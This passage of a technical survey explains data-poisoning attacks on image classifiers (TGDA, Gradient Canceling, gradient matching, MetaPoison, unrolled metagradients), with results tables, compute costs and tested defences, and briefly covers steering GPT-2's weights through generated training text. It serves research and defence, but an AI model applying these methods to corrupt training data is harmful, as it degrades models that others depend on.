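On logistic regression, TGDA only matched the best older attack, though it took 1.1 hours instead of 19. On the neural networks, it was clearly stronger than all the other attacks. It more than doubled the error rates of both the convolutional network, from 0.87% to 1.98%, and ResNet-18, from 5.05% to 10.59%.

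Back-gradient needed about 90 days for the MNIST convolutional network because it optimised 1,260 images one after another. TGDA was only 29 times faster, even though it replaced those 1,260 separate optimisations with one, so each of its steps must have taken far more computation. Back-gradient's original tests had used 1,000 training images, where a 3% budget means only 30 poisoned ones. Lu and colleagues point out that small training sets like this hide how long a sequential attack would take at full size. Small sets also make the attack look stronger, because back-gradient and the support vector machine attack both did less damage on larger ones at the same budget.

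Even TGDA was too slow to run directly on ResNet-18, so the researchers split the data into eight parts and attacked each part on its own GPU. If the 162 hours are elapsed time, the attack used up to 1,300 GPU-hours. Each attack was computed against a learner trained on only an eighth of the data, yet the combined poison still worked on a network trained on all of it.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models such as ResNets and larger datasets such as ImageNet still took a lot of computation to poison. They also wanted a poisoning budget of ε to reduce accuracy by far more than ε, as it does in some simpler problems, but TGDA did not achieve this. With a 3% budget, it reduced accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on every MNIST model and by at most 5.54 points on CIFAR-10. At very large budgets, the loss of accuracy was well below the budget.

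### How many steps each side should take

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of steps that each side takes per round on MNIST:

| Attacker's steps | Learner's steps | Points lost, logistic regression | Points lost, three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.79 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.06 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.57 | 1.19 |

The attack failed almost completely when the learner never updated its parameters, as in the one-parameter example. One learner step per round restored most of the damage. Twenty attacker steps per learner step did the most damage but required ten times as much computation as the default, because each attacker step needs a new linear solve.

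The last row is harder to explain, because the attack is weaker than the default even though both sides take at least as many steps as in any other row. The attacker's objective may have many local maxima, and the extra steps may have led to a worse one.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong model

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to choose a stand-in. The next table shows the points of accuracy lost on MNIST when the stand-in and the victim differ:

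| Stand-in used to make the poison | Victim: logistic regression | Victim: three-layer network | Victim: convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made with the convolutional network as the surrogate harmed all three victim models, while poison made with either of the other two surrogates was much weaker against models other than its own. The convolutional network's poison even damaged logistic regression more than the poison made for logistic regression did. The attack on logistic regression, the convex model, had therefore stopped short of the optimum, even though the hypergradient is most reliable for that model.

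### Filtering the poison

Lu and colleagues tested three filters on MNIST, each removing 3% of the training points. The first removes the points with the highest loss, and the second removes those with the highest influence. The third, Sever, computes every point's loss gradient, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the points whose gradients are outliers along that direction.

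The loss and influence filters barely helped the convolutional network, which still lost 1.10 points instead of 1.11. With Sever, it lost 0.98. Logistic regression benefited more, losing 2.45 points with the influence filter and 2.13 with Sever, compared with 2.79 undefended. The researchers conclude that Sever significantly weakens TGDA, but on both networks it removed only about 12% of the damage. The influence filter relies on the same kind of inverse-Hessian products as the attack, so errors in those products may partly explain why it helped the networks so little.

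A fourth defence, MaxUp, keeps all the data but trains on the worst of several randomly perturbed copies of each image. It left the damage to both networks unchanged.

### Freezing most of the network

TGDA's modest results on networks might be due to the networks' non-convex training loss. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, later attacked a convex case, in which the learner freezes a network already trained on unlabelled images and trains only a new linear layer on top. For a ResNet-18 with 512 output features and ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 weights, so even its full Hessian is small enough to store.

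At a budget of 3% on CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered accuracy by 4.28 points when the frozen network had been pre-trained on the same images, and by 5.19 points when it was a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. These losses are similar to the 5.54 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so a convex learner did not make the attack much stronger. The attacker's problem was still non-convex because every poisoned image had to pass through the frozen network.

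Lu, Yang and colleagues then required the poison to stay within the pixel range of clean images and penalised its distance from the originals. The losses fell to 2.19 and 3.32 points. Without these constraints, raising the poison budget about 33-fold, from 3% to 100%, increased the first loss about 4.5-fold, from 4.28 points to 19.33.

### K-FAC in place of conjugate gradient

In March 2026, Liao, Dangel and Yu replaced the conjugate-gradient solver with K-FAC in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature with two small matrices that are easy to invert. The attacker refits these matrices as the model changes and applies their inverses to the validation gradient. The poisoning attack uses a variant of K-FAC that builds one of the matrices from gradients for the actual training labels. Ordinary training already computes those gradients,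 so the variant needs no extra backward pass.

They set the damping to 0.001 and split it between the two matrices. This keeps the inverse simple but damps some directions much more heavily than ordinary damping would. With an equal split, each matrix's eigenvalues rise by √0.001, or about 0.032. If one matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 and the other has an eigenvalue of 0, their product rises from 0 to 0.033, compared with 0.001 under ordinary damping.

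Liao and colleagues reran the poisoning task at a budget of 3%, with 20 learner updates for every attacker update, and averaged five runs:

| Data and model | Points lost, conjugate gradient | Points lost, K-FAC | Hours, conjugate gradient | Hours, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.78 | 5.40 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.48 | 3.99 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 2.04 | 3.44 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

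K-FAC did more damage than conjugate gradient in less time on all three models, and each of its accuracy losses was larger than the 3% budget. The MNIST results for conjugate gradient closely match those from 2022, so K-FAC's gain there looks solid. The CIFAR-10 gain is less convincing because conjugate gradient lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 2.04 points in the rerun, compared with 4.29 in the original experiments. K-FAC's 3.44 is also below the original figure. The two setups differed in clean accuracy, which was 64.30% in the rerun and 69.44% originally, and in step sizes, which the rerun reversed to 0.1 for the attacker and 0.01 for the learner.

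Noise is one likely reason the approximation beats a solver designed to find the exact answer, even on logistic regression. The attack estimates curvature from batches of 1,000 MNIST images, and conjugate gradient is sensitive to errors in those estimates. Liao and colleagues saw this in data hypercleaning, a related task where the outer problem weights each noisily labelled training example so that the trained model does well on clean validation data. With a linear model, K-FAC did better than conjugate gradient on small batches, but the gap closed as the batches grew. The heavier damping may also have led the attack to a better local maximum, and the poisoning experiments can't separate the two explanations.

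Stopping an iterative solver early is another source of error. In a linear regression with 100 data points and 500 parameters, ten iterations of conjugate gradient left a relative error of 7.8% in the inverse, and 50 terms of the Neumann series left 14%. K-FAC's error was 0.76%, but this comparison favors K-FAC because its simplifications are exact for linear regression.

### Larger models, but not yet larger attacks

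Liao and colleagues measured how K-FAC scales on data hypercleaning, which needs the same inverse-Hessian product as poisoning. Their largest model was BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters. The table shows test accuracy and total time on TREC, a dataset of questions sorted by type:

| Solver | Accuracy, one layer trained | Time | Accuracy, all 12 layers trained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
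| K-FAC | 77.62% | 773 s | 63.67% | 1,988 s |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 iterations | 75.60% | 964 s | 62.79% | 4,610 s |
| Neumann series, 10 terms | 70.73% | 1,682 s | 61.53% | 8,729 s |
| No curvature | 62.93% | 603 s | 59.80% | 1,039 s |

K-FAC's speed advantage grows with the number of trained layers. When all 12 were trained, it took less than half as long as three iterations of conjugate gradient. It also used less memory than both iterative solvers and only slightly more than the method that ignores curvature. On the full model, its accuracy advantage over conjugate gradient was smaller than the variation between runs.

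Every method did worse when training the whole model than when training one layer. Liao and colleagues suggest that hypergradients are more stable when the learner has fewer parameters. If this also holds for poisoning, a faster solver alone won't make attacks on large models effective.

An attacker can save more time by refitting the curvature less often. On ResNet-18, refitting K-FAC every ten steps instead of every step cut the time per step from 0.69 to 0.26 seconds, while the best test loss rose from 1.24 to 1.35. EK-FAC, the version with corrected eigenvalues, took 0.62 seconds per step when refitted every five steps and reached a loss of 1.24, so it offered no clear advantage over plain K-FAC.

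The largest network that Liao and colleagues attacked by adding poisoned points was the small CIFAR-10 model, which has two convolutional layers. They also attacked ResNet-18, but with unlearnable examples, where the attacker perturbs every training image. They made the perturbations using a small convolutional network in place of ResNet-18, and allowed changes of up to 25/255 of the brightness range because most of the bilevel methods had little effect below that. Conjugate gradient reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.36% to 78.23% in 11.5 hours, and K-FAC reduced it to 42.33% in 3.8 hours. Error-minimising noise, which requires no hypergradient, reduced it to 32.71% in less than half an hour.

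## Attacks that avoid differentiating the learner's response

The attacker needs the inverse Hessian to calculate how the trained model changes when the poison changes. An attacker who picks a bad model in advance and holds it fixed can skip this calculation. Gradient Canceling, a 2023 attack by Lu and colleagues, uses this idea and extends the KKT attack on linear classifiers to other models, including neural networks.

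### Choosing the model before the data

Call the chosen model w†. A learner that reaches w† will stay there if the gradient of the training loss is zero at that point. Let g_D be the average gradient of the clean training points at w†, and g_P the average gradient of the poisoned points. The attacker wants

g_D + ε g_P = 0.

Gradient Canceling starts with a random sample of clean points and moves them to minimise ½‖r‖², where r = g_D + ε g_P is the part of the gradient that has not yet cancelled. The derivative with respect to poisoned point i is

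(1/n) Bᵢᵀ r,

where Bᵢ is the point's mixed derivative. The hypergradient also multiplies Bᵢᵀ by a vector, but that vector is v, which the attacker gets by solving Hv = g. Here the attacker gets r by adding up ordinary gradients, and only has to compute g_D once.

The earlier one-parameter model has clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2). Suppose the attacker wants the learner to end at w = 0. At w = 0, the clean points' gradients add up to −5, and a poisoned point with input 1 and label y has gradient −y. Setting y = −5 makes the total gradient zero, and we saw earlier that adding this point to the training data gives w = 0.

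Each step computes one gradient and one mixed product per poisoned point. If the two take equally long, a step at a 3% budget requires the same computation as 6% of an epoch of ordinary training, so the 1,000 passes that Lu and colleagues ran are equivalent to 60 epochs.

The target models come from gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), which directly shifts a trained model's parameters in a direction that raises the loss. A relative shift of 50% lowered the accuracy of the MNIST convolutional network by 24.78 points. TGDA, the attack described in the previous section, shifted the same network's parameters by 74% but lowered its accuracy by only 1.11 points, so the direction of the shift matters much more than its size.

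### Which models the attacker can reach

To cancel g_D, the poison's average gradient must equal −g_D/ε, a vector that gets longer as the budget ε shrinks. Whether any poison can achieve this depends on the gradients that single points can produce.

In least-squares regression, an attacker can reach any target with any budget above zero. A poison point with input x and label y has gradient (w†·x − y)x, which the attacker can make as long as necessary by choosing an extreme label. When Lu and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data, the attack reached its target at every budget, but the poison lay further from the clean data when the budget was small. The result depends on the attacker being free to choose any values. If the attacker in the one-parameter example had to keep inputs between 0 and 2 and labels between −1 and 1, no point could contribute more than 2 towards cancelling the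 −5, so the attack would need at least three points.

Logistic regression with two classes does have a threshold. Let t be a training point's score under w†, positive if w† classifies the point correctly and larger if it does so more confidently. The inner product of w† with the point's gradient is

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

A negative value means the point pushes the learner to lengthen w†. This push is weak near the boundary, where t is small, and far on the correct side, where the loss is almost flat. It peaks at 0.2785, when t ≈ 1.28. Misclassified points push the learner to shorten w†, and that push has no upper limit.

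If the clean data push inwards, so that w†·g_D is positive, the poison has to supply an equal outward push. The smallest budget that can do this is

τ = w†·g_D / 0.2785,

or zero if the inner product is negative. For example, an inner product of 0.1 requires a budget of at least 36%. Lu and colleagues prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a budget above τ is also sufficient if the attacker can use any input at all. They checked this on 200 points in the plane, using targets that misclassified every point. Gradient Canceling brought accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget was at least τ, and failed to do so below it.

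With more than two classes, the corresponding constant is larger, about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. Meeting the threshold is then still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the threshold comes from a single inner product, while the attacker has to cancel every entry in a matrix of gradients.

The same holds for a neural network, whose last layer is a linear classifier applied to learned features. The threshold depends only on that layer's gradient, but the poison must also cancel the gradients of every earlier layer. Real inputs may not produce the features needed to do this. Even complete cancellation may not be enough, because the target parameters may be a saddle point or a minimum that the learner never reaches.

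### A limit on targets, not on damage

The threshold applies to one target model at a time, so a high value does not show that the learner is safe, since another harmful model may have a lower one. The threshold also does not measure how hard it is to compute the poison.

For logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, such a model always exists. Dividing w† by a constant changes its confidence but not its predictions, and lowers τ towards zero. Suppose a correct classifier u gives every clean point a score of 1. The model −u/65 gets every point wrong with very little confidence, and its threshold is only 2.8%, so a 3% budget could reduce accuracy to zero. However, the poisoned points would have to lie about 80 times as far from the boundary as the clean ones, which is impossible for images with valid pixel values.

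For logistic regression on MNIST, halving the target lowered the threshold from 115% to 54% and raised the damage at a 3% budget from 22.97 points to 44.11. With a 100% budget, the retrained model lost 79.55 points, more than the target's 70.87, so the learner had not reached the target exactly.

These percentages use the two-class constant, although MNIST has ten classes. Lu and colleagues prefer this constant because it predicts the experiments better, but it is not a proven limit. For example, TGDA produced one of their target logistic models with a 100% budget. The two-class threshold for that model is 233%, which would put it out of reach at that budget, while the ten-class formula gives about 59%.

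### Results at a 3% budget

The table shows percentage points of accuracy lost after retraining from scratch. Gradient matching, explained below, is a related attack that aligns gradients without choosing a target model.

| Data and model | TGDA, 3% | Gradient matching, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% | Target model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 3.33 | 22.97 | 67.01 | 70.87 |
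| MNIST, three-layer network | 1.50 | 2.82 | 6.10 | 12.05 | 20.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.11 | 2.01 | 9.55 | 23.80 | 24.78 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 13.73 | 18.33 | 21.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 13.22 | 20.15 | 24.77 |

TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. Gradient Canceling did at least twice as much damage as either of the other two attacks on every model, though *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports a weaker result using the attack as a baseline.

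None of the five targets was reachable at 3%. Even with the larger constants for 10 and 200 classes, their thresholds range from about 10% to 63%. The attack worked by cancelling part of the gradient, and the learner converged to a model that was less harmful than the target but much worse than the clean one.

The attacker in these MNIST experiments could also use pixel values that no clean image contains. Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data cut the damage by 39% to 51%. The next table shows this, along with three defences from the previous section. Each cell gives the points lost without clipping and then with it:

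| MNIST model, 3% budget | No defence | Influence filter | Sever | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 / 11.28 | 21.99 / 11.17 | 12.81 / 9.66 | 22.59 / 11.26 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 / 3.25 | 5.59 / 3.16 | 3.22 / 2.26 | 6.08 / 3.24 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 / 5.87 | 8.57 / 5.56 | 5.55 / 4.36 | 9.39 / 5.83 |

(The first figure for logistic regression differs slightly between experiments.) The clipped attack still did far more damage than TGDA. But the clipping tests cover only MNIST, so we don't know how much of ResNet-18's 13.73-point loss would remain if the poison had to consist of valid images.

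A similar problem limited an attack on a privacy defence in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). Gradient cancelling broke the defence when the attacker could insert gradients directly, but not when the attacker had to submit inputs. In the simple network the study used, inputs could in principle produce gradients in the right direction, but the main difficulty was giving them the right size.

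Sever, which removes points with outlying gradients, was the only filter that helped much. Once a model is fully trained, the clean and poisoned gradients cancel, so at a 3% budget the average poisoned gradient must be 33 times as large as the average clean one. Both averages grow as the poison pulls the model further from the clean minimum, which makes a damaging attack easier to detect. At a 100% budget the two averages are the same size, which may be why Sever undid only 12% of the damage to the convolutional network at that budget, compared with 42% at 3%.

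Lu and colleagues also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, which divides the training set into many parts, trains a classifier on each and predicts by majority vote. One poisoned point can affect only one part, so a test image's prediction is guaranteed not to change if the majority is large enough. Against a poisoning budget of 0.8%, using 1,200 parts reduced logistic regression's accuracy loss from 8.25 points to 4.68, but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.02 points. For the convolutional network, the defence did more harm than the attack. It recovered 1.11 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.60, because each classifier had so few images to learn from.

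### Aligning gradients at a frozen model

Gradient matching does not need a target model. The attacker trains a clean model, freezes it, and alters the poison until its training gradient points in a direction that would lead the learner to harm itself. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, introduced it as a targeted attack. If a is the gradient of the loss that the attacker wants to lower and q is the summed training gradient of the poisoned points, the attacker minimises

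1 − (a·q) / (‖a‖ ‖q‖).

This quantity is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. In that case, a small step that lowers the learner's loss on the poison also lowers the attacker's loss. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary greatly during training, and no single poison could match them throughout.

Each update to the poisoned images differentiates one set of gradients and uses only those images. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet in less than four GPU-hours, starting from a public pre-trained model. They estimate that MetaPoison, which differentiates through some of the learner's steps, would need more than 500 GPU-days.

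Gradient matching needs less computation because it ignores curvature. To raise the validation loss, an availability attacker could set a = −g. Apart from the correction for length, each poisoned point would then move along −Bᵢᵀg, which is the hypergradient −BᵢᵀH⁻¹g without the inverse Hessian. This direction is correct if the learner takes one step from the frozen model, but it is less accurate over a full training run because gradient matching gives no extra weight to the flat directions.

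Geiping and colleagues prove that the attacker's loss falls at every step if the gradients stay aligned and the learner's steps are small enough. The proof assumes alignment throughout training, but the attacker enforces it only at the frozen model. In their test on ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, turned the method into an availability attack by perturbing every training image. Their attacker's loss is

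−log(1 − the probability the model gives to the correct class).

Reversing the sign of the usual loss would work poorly for a trained model, because that loss has almost no gradient on images the model classifies confidently. The new loss is steepest on those images.

Perturbations of up to 8/255 of the brightness range lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.16% to 36.83%, while random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.52%. On ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy from 65.70% to 37.58%. The previous section's inverse-Hessian availability attacks were not run on any dataset that large. The result depends on how the victim trains. With a different, widely used CIFAR-10 training routine, ResNet-18 reached 55.34% accuracy under the same attack.

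The attacker can estimate the harmful gradient from a small fraction of the images. When Fowl and colleagues used a tenth of them to train the frozen model and estimate the gradient, the victim's accuracy fell to 44.09%, compared with 46.66% when they used all of them. Optimising each image separately lowered accuracy further, to 36.42%, so a publisher could perturb photographs one at a time as users upload them. With a twentieth of the images, separate optimisation left accuracy at 59.59%.

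Fowl and colleagues also tried training with DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent that shortens long gradients and adds noise. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisoned points tend to have longer gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. In these earlier experiments, DP-SGD halved the damage from random label flipping. It did not help against gradient matching, where accuracy was 44.18% with DP-SGD and 44.82% without a defense. Fowl and colleagues added very little noise, and when every image carries a small perturbation, there may be no unusually long gradients to shorten.

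These large effects come from altering the whole training set. When Lu and colleagues adapted gradient matching to add 3% more training examples, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.01 percentage points, about the same as TGDA. They suggest that it does worse than Gradient Canceling because aligned gradients may still have the wrong size and because the method doesn't ensure that the learner ends at a particular bad model.

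Having to fix the poison before training also weakens an attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the model's current weights and makes new poison at every training step. The attacker first computes a harmful gradient, for example one that makes the learner's update increase the loss, and then searches for images and labels that produce a gradient close to it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poison. An attacker might have this access if the learner trains on a live stream of contributions and shares its weights, but someone who plants images on the web does not.

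### Penalising a model that has not finished training

Gradient Canceling needs a target, and its results depend on how well the attacker chooses one. Penalty methods let the attacker choose the model and the poison together. Mehra and Hamm treat w as another unknown and penalise any remaining training gradient. For poisoning, the attacker must

minimise over P and w: −L(V, w) + ½γ ‖∇L(D ∪ P, w)‖².

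The first term rewards a high validation loss, and the second keeps w close to a model that the learner could reach. The attacker alternates between improving w and improving P while gradually increasing the weight γ.

This avoids solving Hv = g because the leftover training gradient does the same job. At the best w for a given P, the two terms balance:

γ H ∇L(D ∪ P, w) = g.

The leftover gradient is therefore v/γ. When the attacker differentiates the penalty with respect to the poison, γ cancels, leaving the hypergradient formula evaluated at a model slightly away from the true minimum. In the one-parameter example with a poisoned label of 0, the exact derivative is −1/36. The penalty method gives −1/35 with γ = 1 and −1/35.9 with γ = 10.

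Each update of w still needs a Hessian-vector product. The method has the same theoretical time and memory requirements as approximate inversion, but Mehra and Hamm found it about twice as fast in their experiments on real data. Starting γ too low can let w move far from anything the learner would reach, while starting it too high gives the attacker's goal little weight. In one test with 6% poison, starting γ at 1, 10 and 100 left the victim's accuracy at 73.38%, 67.59% and 71.96%, respectively.

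For a network, a small gradient does not guarantee a trained model. The two-weight network has zero gradient at the saddle (0, 0), so the penalty is zero there too. To discourage w from settling at such points, Mehra and Hamm add a small multiple λ of the training loss when they update w. This has the same effect as damping the Hessian by λ/γ, so it weakens as γ grows. The method also lets the attacker choose w, so when several models fit the data equally well, it follows the optimistic convention and assumes the learner picks the one that is best for the attacker.

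Mehra and Hamm tested untargeted poisoning on logistic regression, with 1,000 MNIST training images and a clean accuracy of 87%. The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker:

| Poisoned points | Label flipping | Back-gradient | Approximate inverse | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.71% | 85% | 82.09% | 83.29% |
| 3% | 85.17% | 82% | 74.41% | 75.14% |
| 6% | 84.64% | 79% | 66.91% | 67.59% |

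The penalty method did nearly as much damage as the approximate inverse and much more than back-gradient, but the training set was tiny and the learner was convex. The method was also applied to networks in a related task, learning which training labels to trust. With half the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, it reached 79.03% accuracy, compared with 68.08% for the approximate inverse. The paper's only poisoning attack on a deep network was targeted and retrained just the last layer.

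A different penalty removes the Hessian-vector products as well. Instead of the squared gradient, the attacker penalises the gap between the training loss at w and the lowest training loss possible on the same data:

minimise over P and w: −L(V, w) + γ [L(D ∪ P, w) − the minimum of L(D ∪ P, ·)].

The attacker trains two copies of the model, one normally and one with a slight pull towards harm, and compares how their training losses respond to each poisoned point. This needs only first derivatives. In the one-parameter example, γ = 10 gives −1/35.4. However, the two copies become almost identical as γ grows, so any error in training either one is multiplied by γ. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) uses BOME, a method of this type, against systems that learn by trial and error. The attacker corrupts the records the system uses to learn how its environment behaves,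 so that the policy it then learns performs badly in the real environment.

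## Differentiating through the whole training run

The inverse Hessian appears in the attacker's formula because the formula assumes that the learner has reached a minimum. Real learners stop after a fixed number of steps. An attacker who knows those steps can treat them as one long calculation and differentiate it with the chain rule, a method called unrolling. The result is the hypergradient, which recent papers usually call a metagradient, for the model the learner ends up with, whether or not training has converged.

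### The chain rule, one step at a time

Suppose the learner starts at w₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇F(x, wₜ).

A change in the poisoned point x alters the gradient at this step, and it has also altered wₜ through all the earlier steps. Differentiating the update gives one term for each effect:

dwₜ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₜ) dwₜ/dx − ηBₜ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and Hₜ and Bₜ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative at wₜ.

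Working forwards, the attacker would have to update a table with a column for every pixel of every poisoned image. Working backwards takes a single vector u, which starts as the validation gradient at the final weights. For each training step, from the last to the first, the attacker

1. adds −ηBₜᵀu to the hypergradient, and
2. replaces u with u − ηHₜu.

So every step still needs a Hessian-vector product, but there is no linear system to solve and nothing to invert.

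The earlier one-parameter model has clean points (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a poisoned point (1, 0). If the learner starts at w = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.1, it moves to 0.5 and then to 0.7, where the validation gradient is −0.3. The Hessian is 6 and the mixed derivative with respect to the poisoned label is −1. In the backward pass, the last step contributes 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.03. Multiplying u by 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4 shrinks it from −0.3 to −0.12, so the first step contributes −0.012. The total, −0.042, is the exact derivative for a learner that stops after two steps. The inverse-Hessian formula gives −0.05 at w = 0.7, and the derivative for a fully trained learner is −0.028. The unrolled derivative is therefore wrong if the victim trains for longer than the attacker assumed.

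For a long run that settles at a minimum, the two methods agree. H and B hardly change near the minimum, so the contributions add up to

−Bᵀ · η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …] g,

and the series is the Neumann series for the inverse Hessian. LiSSA sums the same series, and stopping it early gives too little weight to flat directions. In unrolling, the series stops where the learner stops. A learner who takes T steps doesn't get far along the flat directions either, so the smaller weight is correct.

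The difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the weights from every training step, in reverse order. One copy of ResNet-18's weights takes 44 megabytes, so storing them for a run of 10,000 steps takes 440 gigabytes. For a model with a billion parameters, the same number of steps takes 40 terabytes, or three times that with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter.

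### Running the training in reverse

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided the storage with back-gradient optimisation, which they adapted from work on tuning training settings. It keeps only the final weights and recovers the earlier ones by undoing the learner's updates one at a time. To undo a step exactly, the attacker would have to add back the gradient at the earlier weights, but these are still unknown, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the one-parameter example, stepping back from 0.7 this way gives 0.62, while the true earlier value was 0.5. The error is smaller when the steps are small. It disappears if the learner uses momentum, where each step follows a running average of past gradients, because the attacker can store the last average and work back from it exactly.

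Exact reversal still magnifies rounding errors. Training pulls runs from different starting points towards the same minimum, so reversing it pushes them apart. In the example, each forward step shrinks the difference between two runs to 40% of its previous size, so each exact backward step multiplies an error by 2.5. After 20 backward steps the error is about 90 million times as large, which is enough for single-precision rounding errors to overwhelm the result.

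Muñoz-González and colleagues used short runs of 60 to 200 training steps. When the attacker controlled 15% of 100 training emails, the attack raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30% and that of a small neural network to 25%. In another experiment, adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 images of three digits raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, but hardly changed that of a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. They suggested that deep networks might be more resilient, though they called the experiment a proof of concept. Gradient Canceling later did substantial damage to an MNIST convolutional network at a 3% budget, so weak optimisation probably explains part of the earlier failure.

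### Looking only a few steps ahead

Another way to save memory is to differentiate through only a few training steps. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) uses two steps, whereas a full training run in its setting would take about 100,000. It copies a partly trained network, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poison, measures the attacker's loss and differentiates back through both steps.

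The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or batch order, and Huang and colleagues found that poison made with one network worked only on that network at that stage of training. So they averaged the gradient over 24 networks, each at a different epoch. Between changes to the poison, they trained every network for one more epoch and gave any that had finished training new random weights.

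They gave three reasons for looking only two steps ahead. The error from leaving out earlier steps falls exponentially as the number of steps grows, numerical errors build up with each step, and the exact derivative of one particular run may fit that run too closely. The exponential rate depends on the curvature, however. With a step size of 0.1 and constant curvature, this is how much of the true response a truncated calculation captures:

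| Curvature of the direction | 1 step | 2 steps | 200 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 18% | 100% |

Two steps capture nearly all of the effect in the steep direction but almost none of it in the flat ones. With a single step, the method ignores curvature, as gradient matching does.

MetaPoison was mainly designed for targeted attacks. By slightly altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it made networks trained from scratch assign the attacker's label to a chosen test image in 40% to 90% of cases. Overall accuracy barely changed unless the attacker altered 10% of the images. When Lu and colleagues adapted the method to lower overall accuracy, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half as much as TGDA did. Truncation may be one reason, since TGDA's linear solver gives more weight to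 flat directions, but the attacks also differ in other ways.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared short and long look-aheads directly in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, though for a different problem. They learned how much weight to give each training example so that a model would do well on a small, trusted dataset. They divided training into segments, differentiated through one segment at a time and updated the data weights after each. With ten segments, each update takes a tenth of the compute needed to differentiate through the whole run, and they used up to 20. Segments of only a few steps did significantly worse, which they think may explain some earlier failures of the approach.

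Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, found a weaker effect. They trained a text generator to write passages that would imprint a 6-by-7-pixel picture on the weights of the language model GPT-2 when GPT-2 trained on them. The generator learned from derivatives through 1, 8 or 96 of GPT-2's training steps. Only a generator that used 96 steps produced a perfect picture, and it took a second attempt with different prompts. Overall, the number of steps was weakly related to success.

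The choice of optimiser mattered more. Differentiating through Adam worked, but differentiating through plain gradient descent failed, even when the final model was trained with Adam. Unrolling automatically accounts for the optimiser, while the formula −BᵀH⁻¹g omits it on the assumption that every optimiser reaches the same minimum.

### Recomputing the past from checkpoints

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, solves the memory problem without truncating or reversing the run. Its algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states during training (the weights and any values the optimiser carries between steps) and recomputes the others as the backward pass reaches them.

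In a run of 10,000 steps, REPLAY first saves ten states, one every 1,000 steps. To work backwards, it loads the state at step 9,000, trains to the end again and saves every hundredth state. It does the same from step 9,900, saving every tenth state, and from step 9,990, saving every state. It then differentiates through the last ten steps in reverse order, discards their states, returns to step 9,980 and recomputes the ten steps from there. Whenever it has used all the states at one level, it goes back to the preceding checkpoint on the level above.

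This run has four levels with at most ten states each, so memory never holds more than about 40 states instead of 10,000. Every training step runs once per level and once more when REPLAY differentiates through it, which makes about five training runs' worth of forward computation. In general, with k states per level, the method needs about k·logₖ(T) states and 1 + logₖ(T) runs. The attacker can choose k to suit the hardware:

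| States per level, k | States in memory | Training runs | Memory for a billion parameters (weights only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 14 | 0.1 TB |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 0.16 TB |
| 100 | 200 | 3 | 0.8 TB |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 40 TB |

REPLAY avoids the error growth that reversal causes because it only trains forwards from saved states. Every repetition must match the original run, so the batch order and all other random choices have to stay fixed. Under these conditions, REPLAY can compute exact hypergradients for models with billions of parameters trained for thousands of steps.

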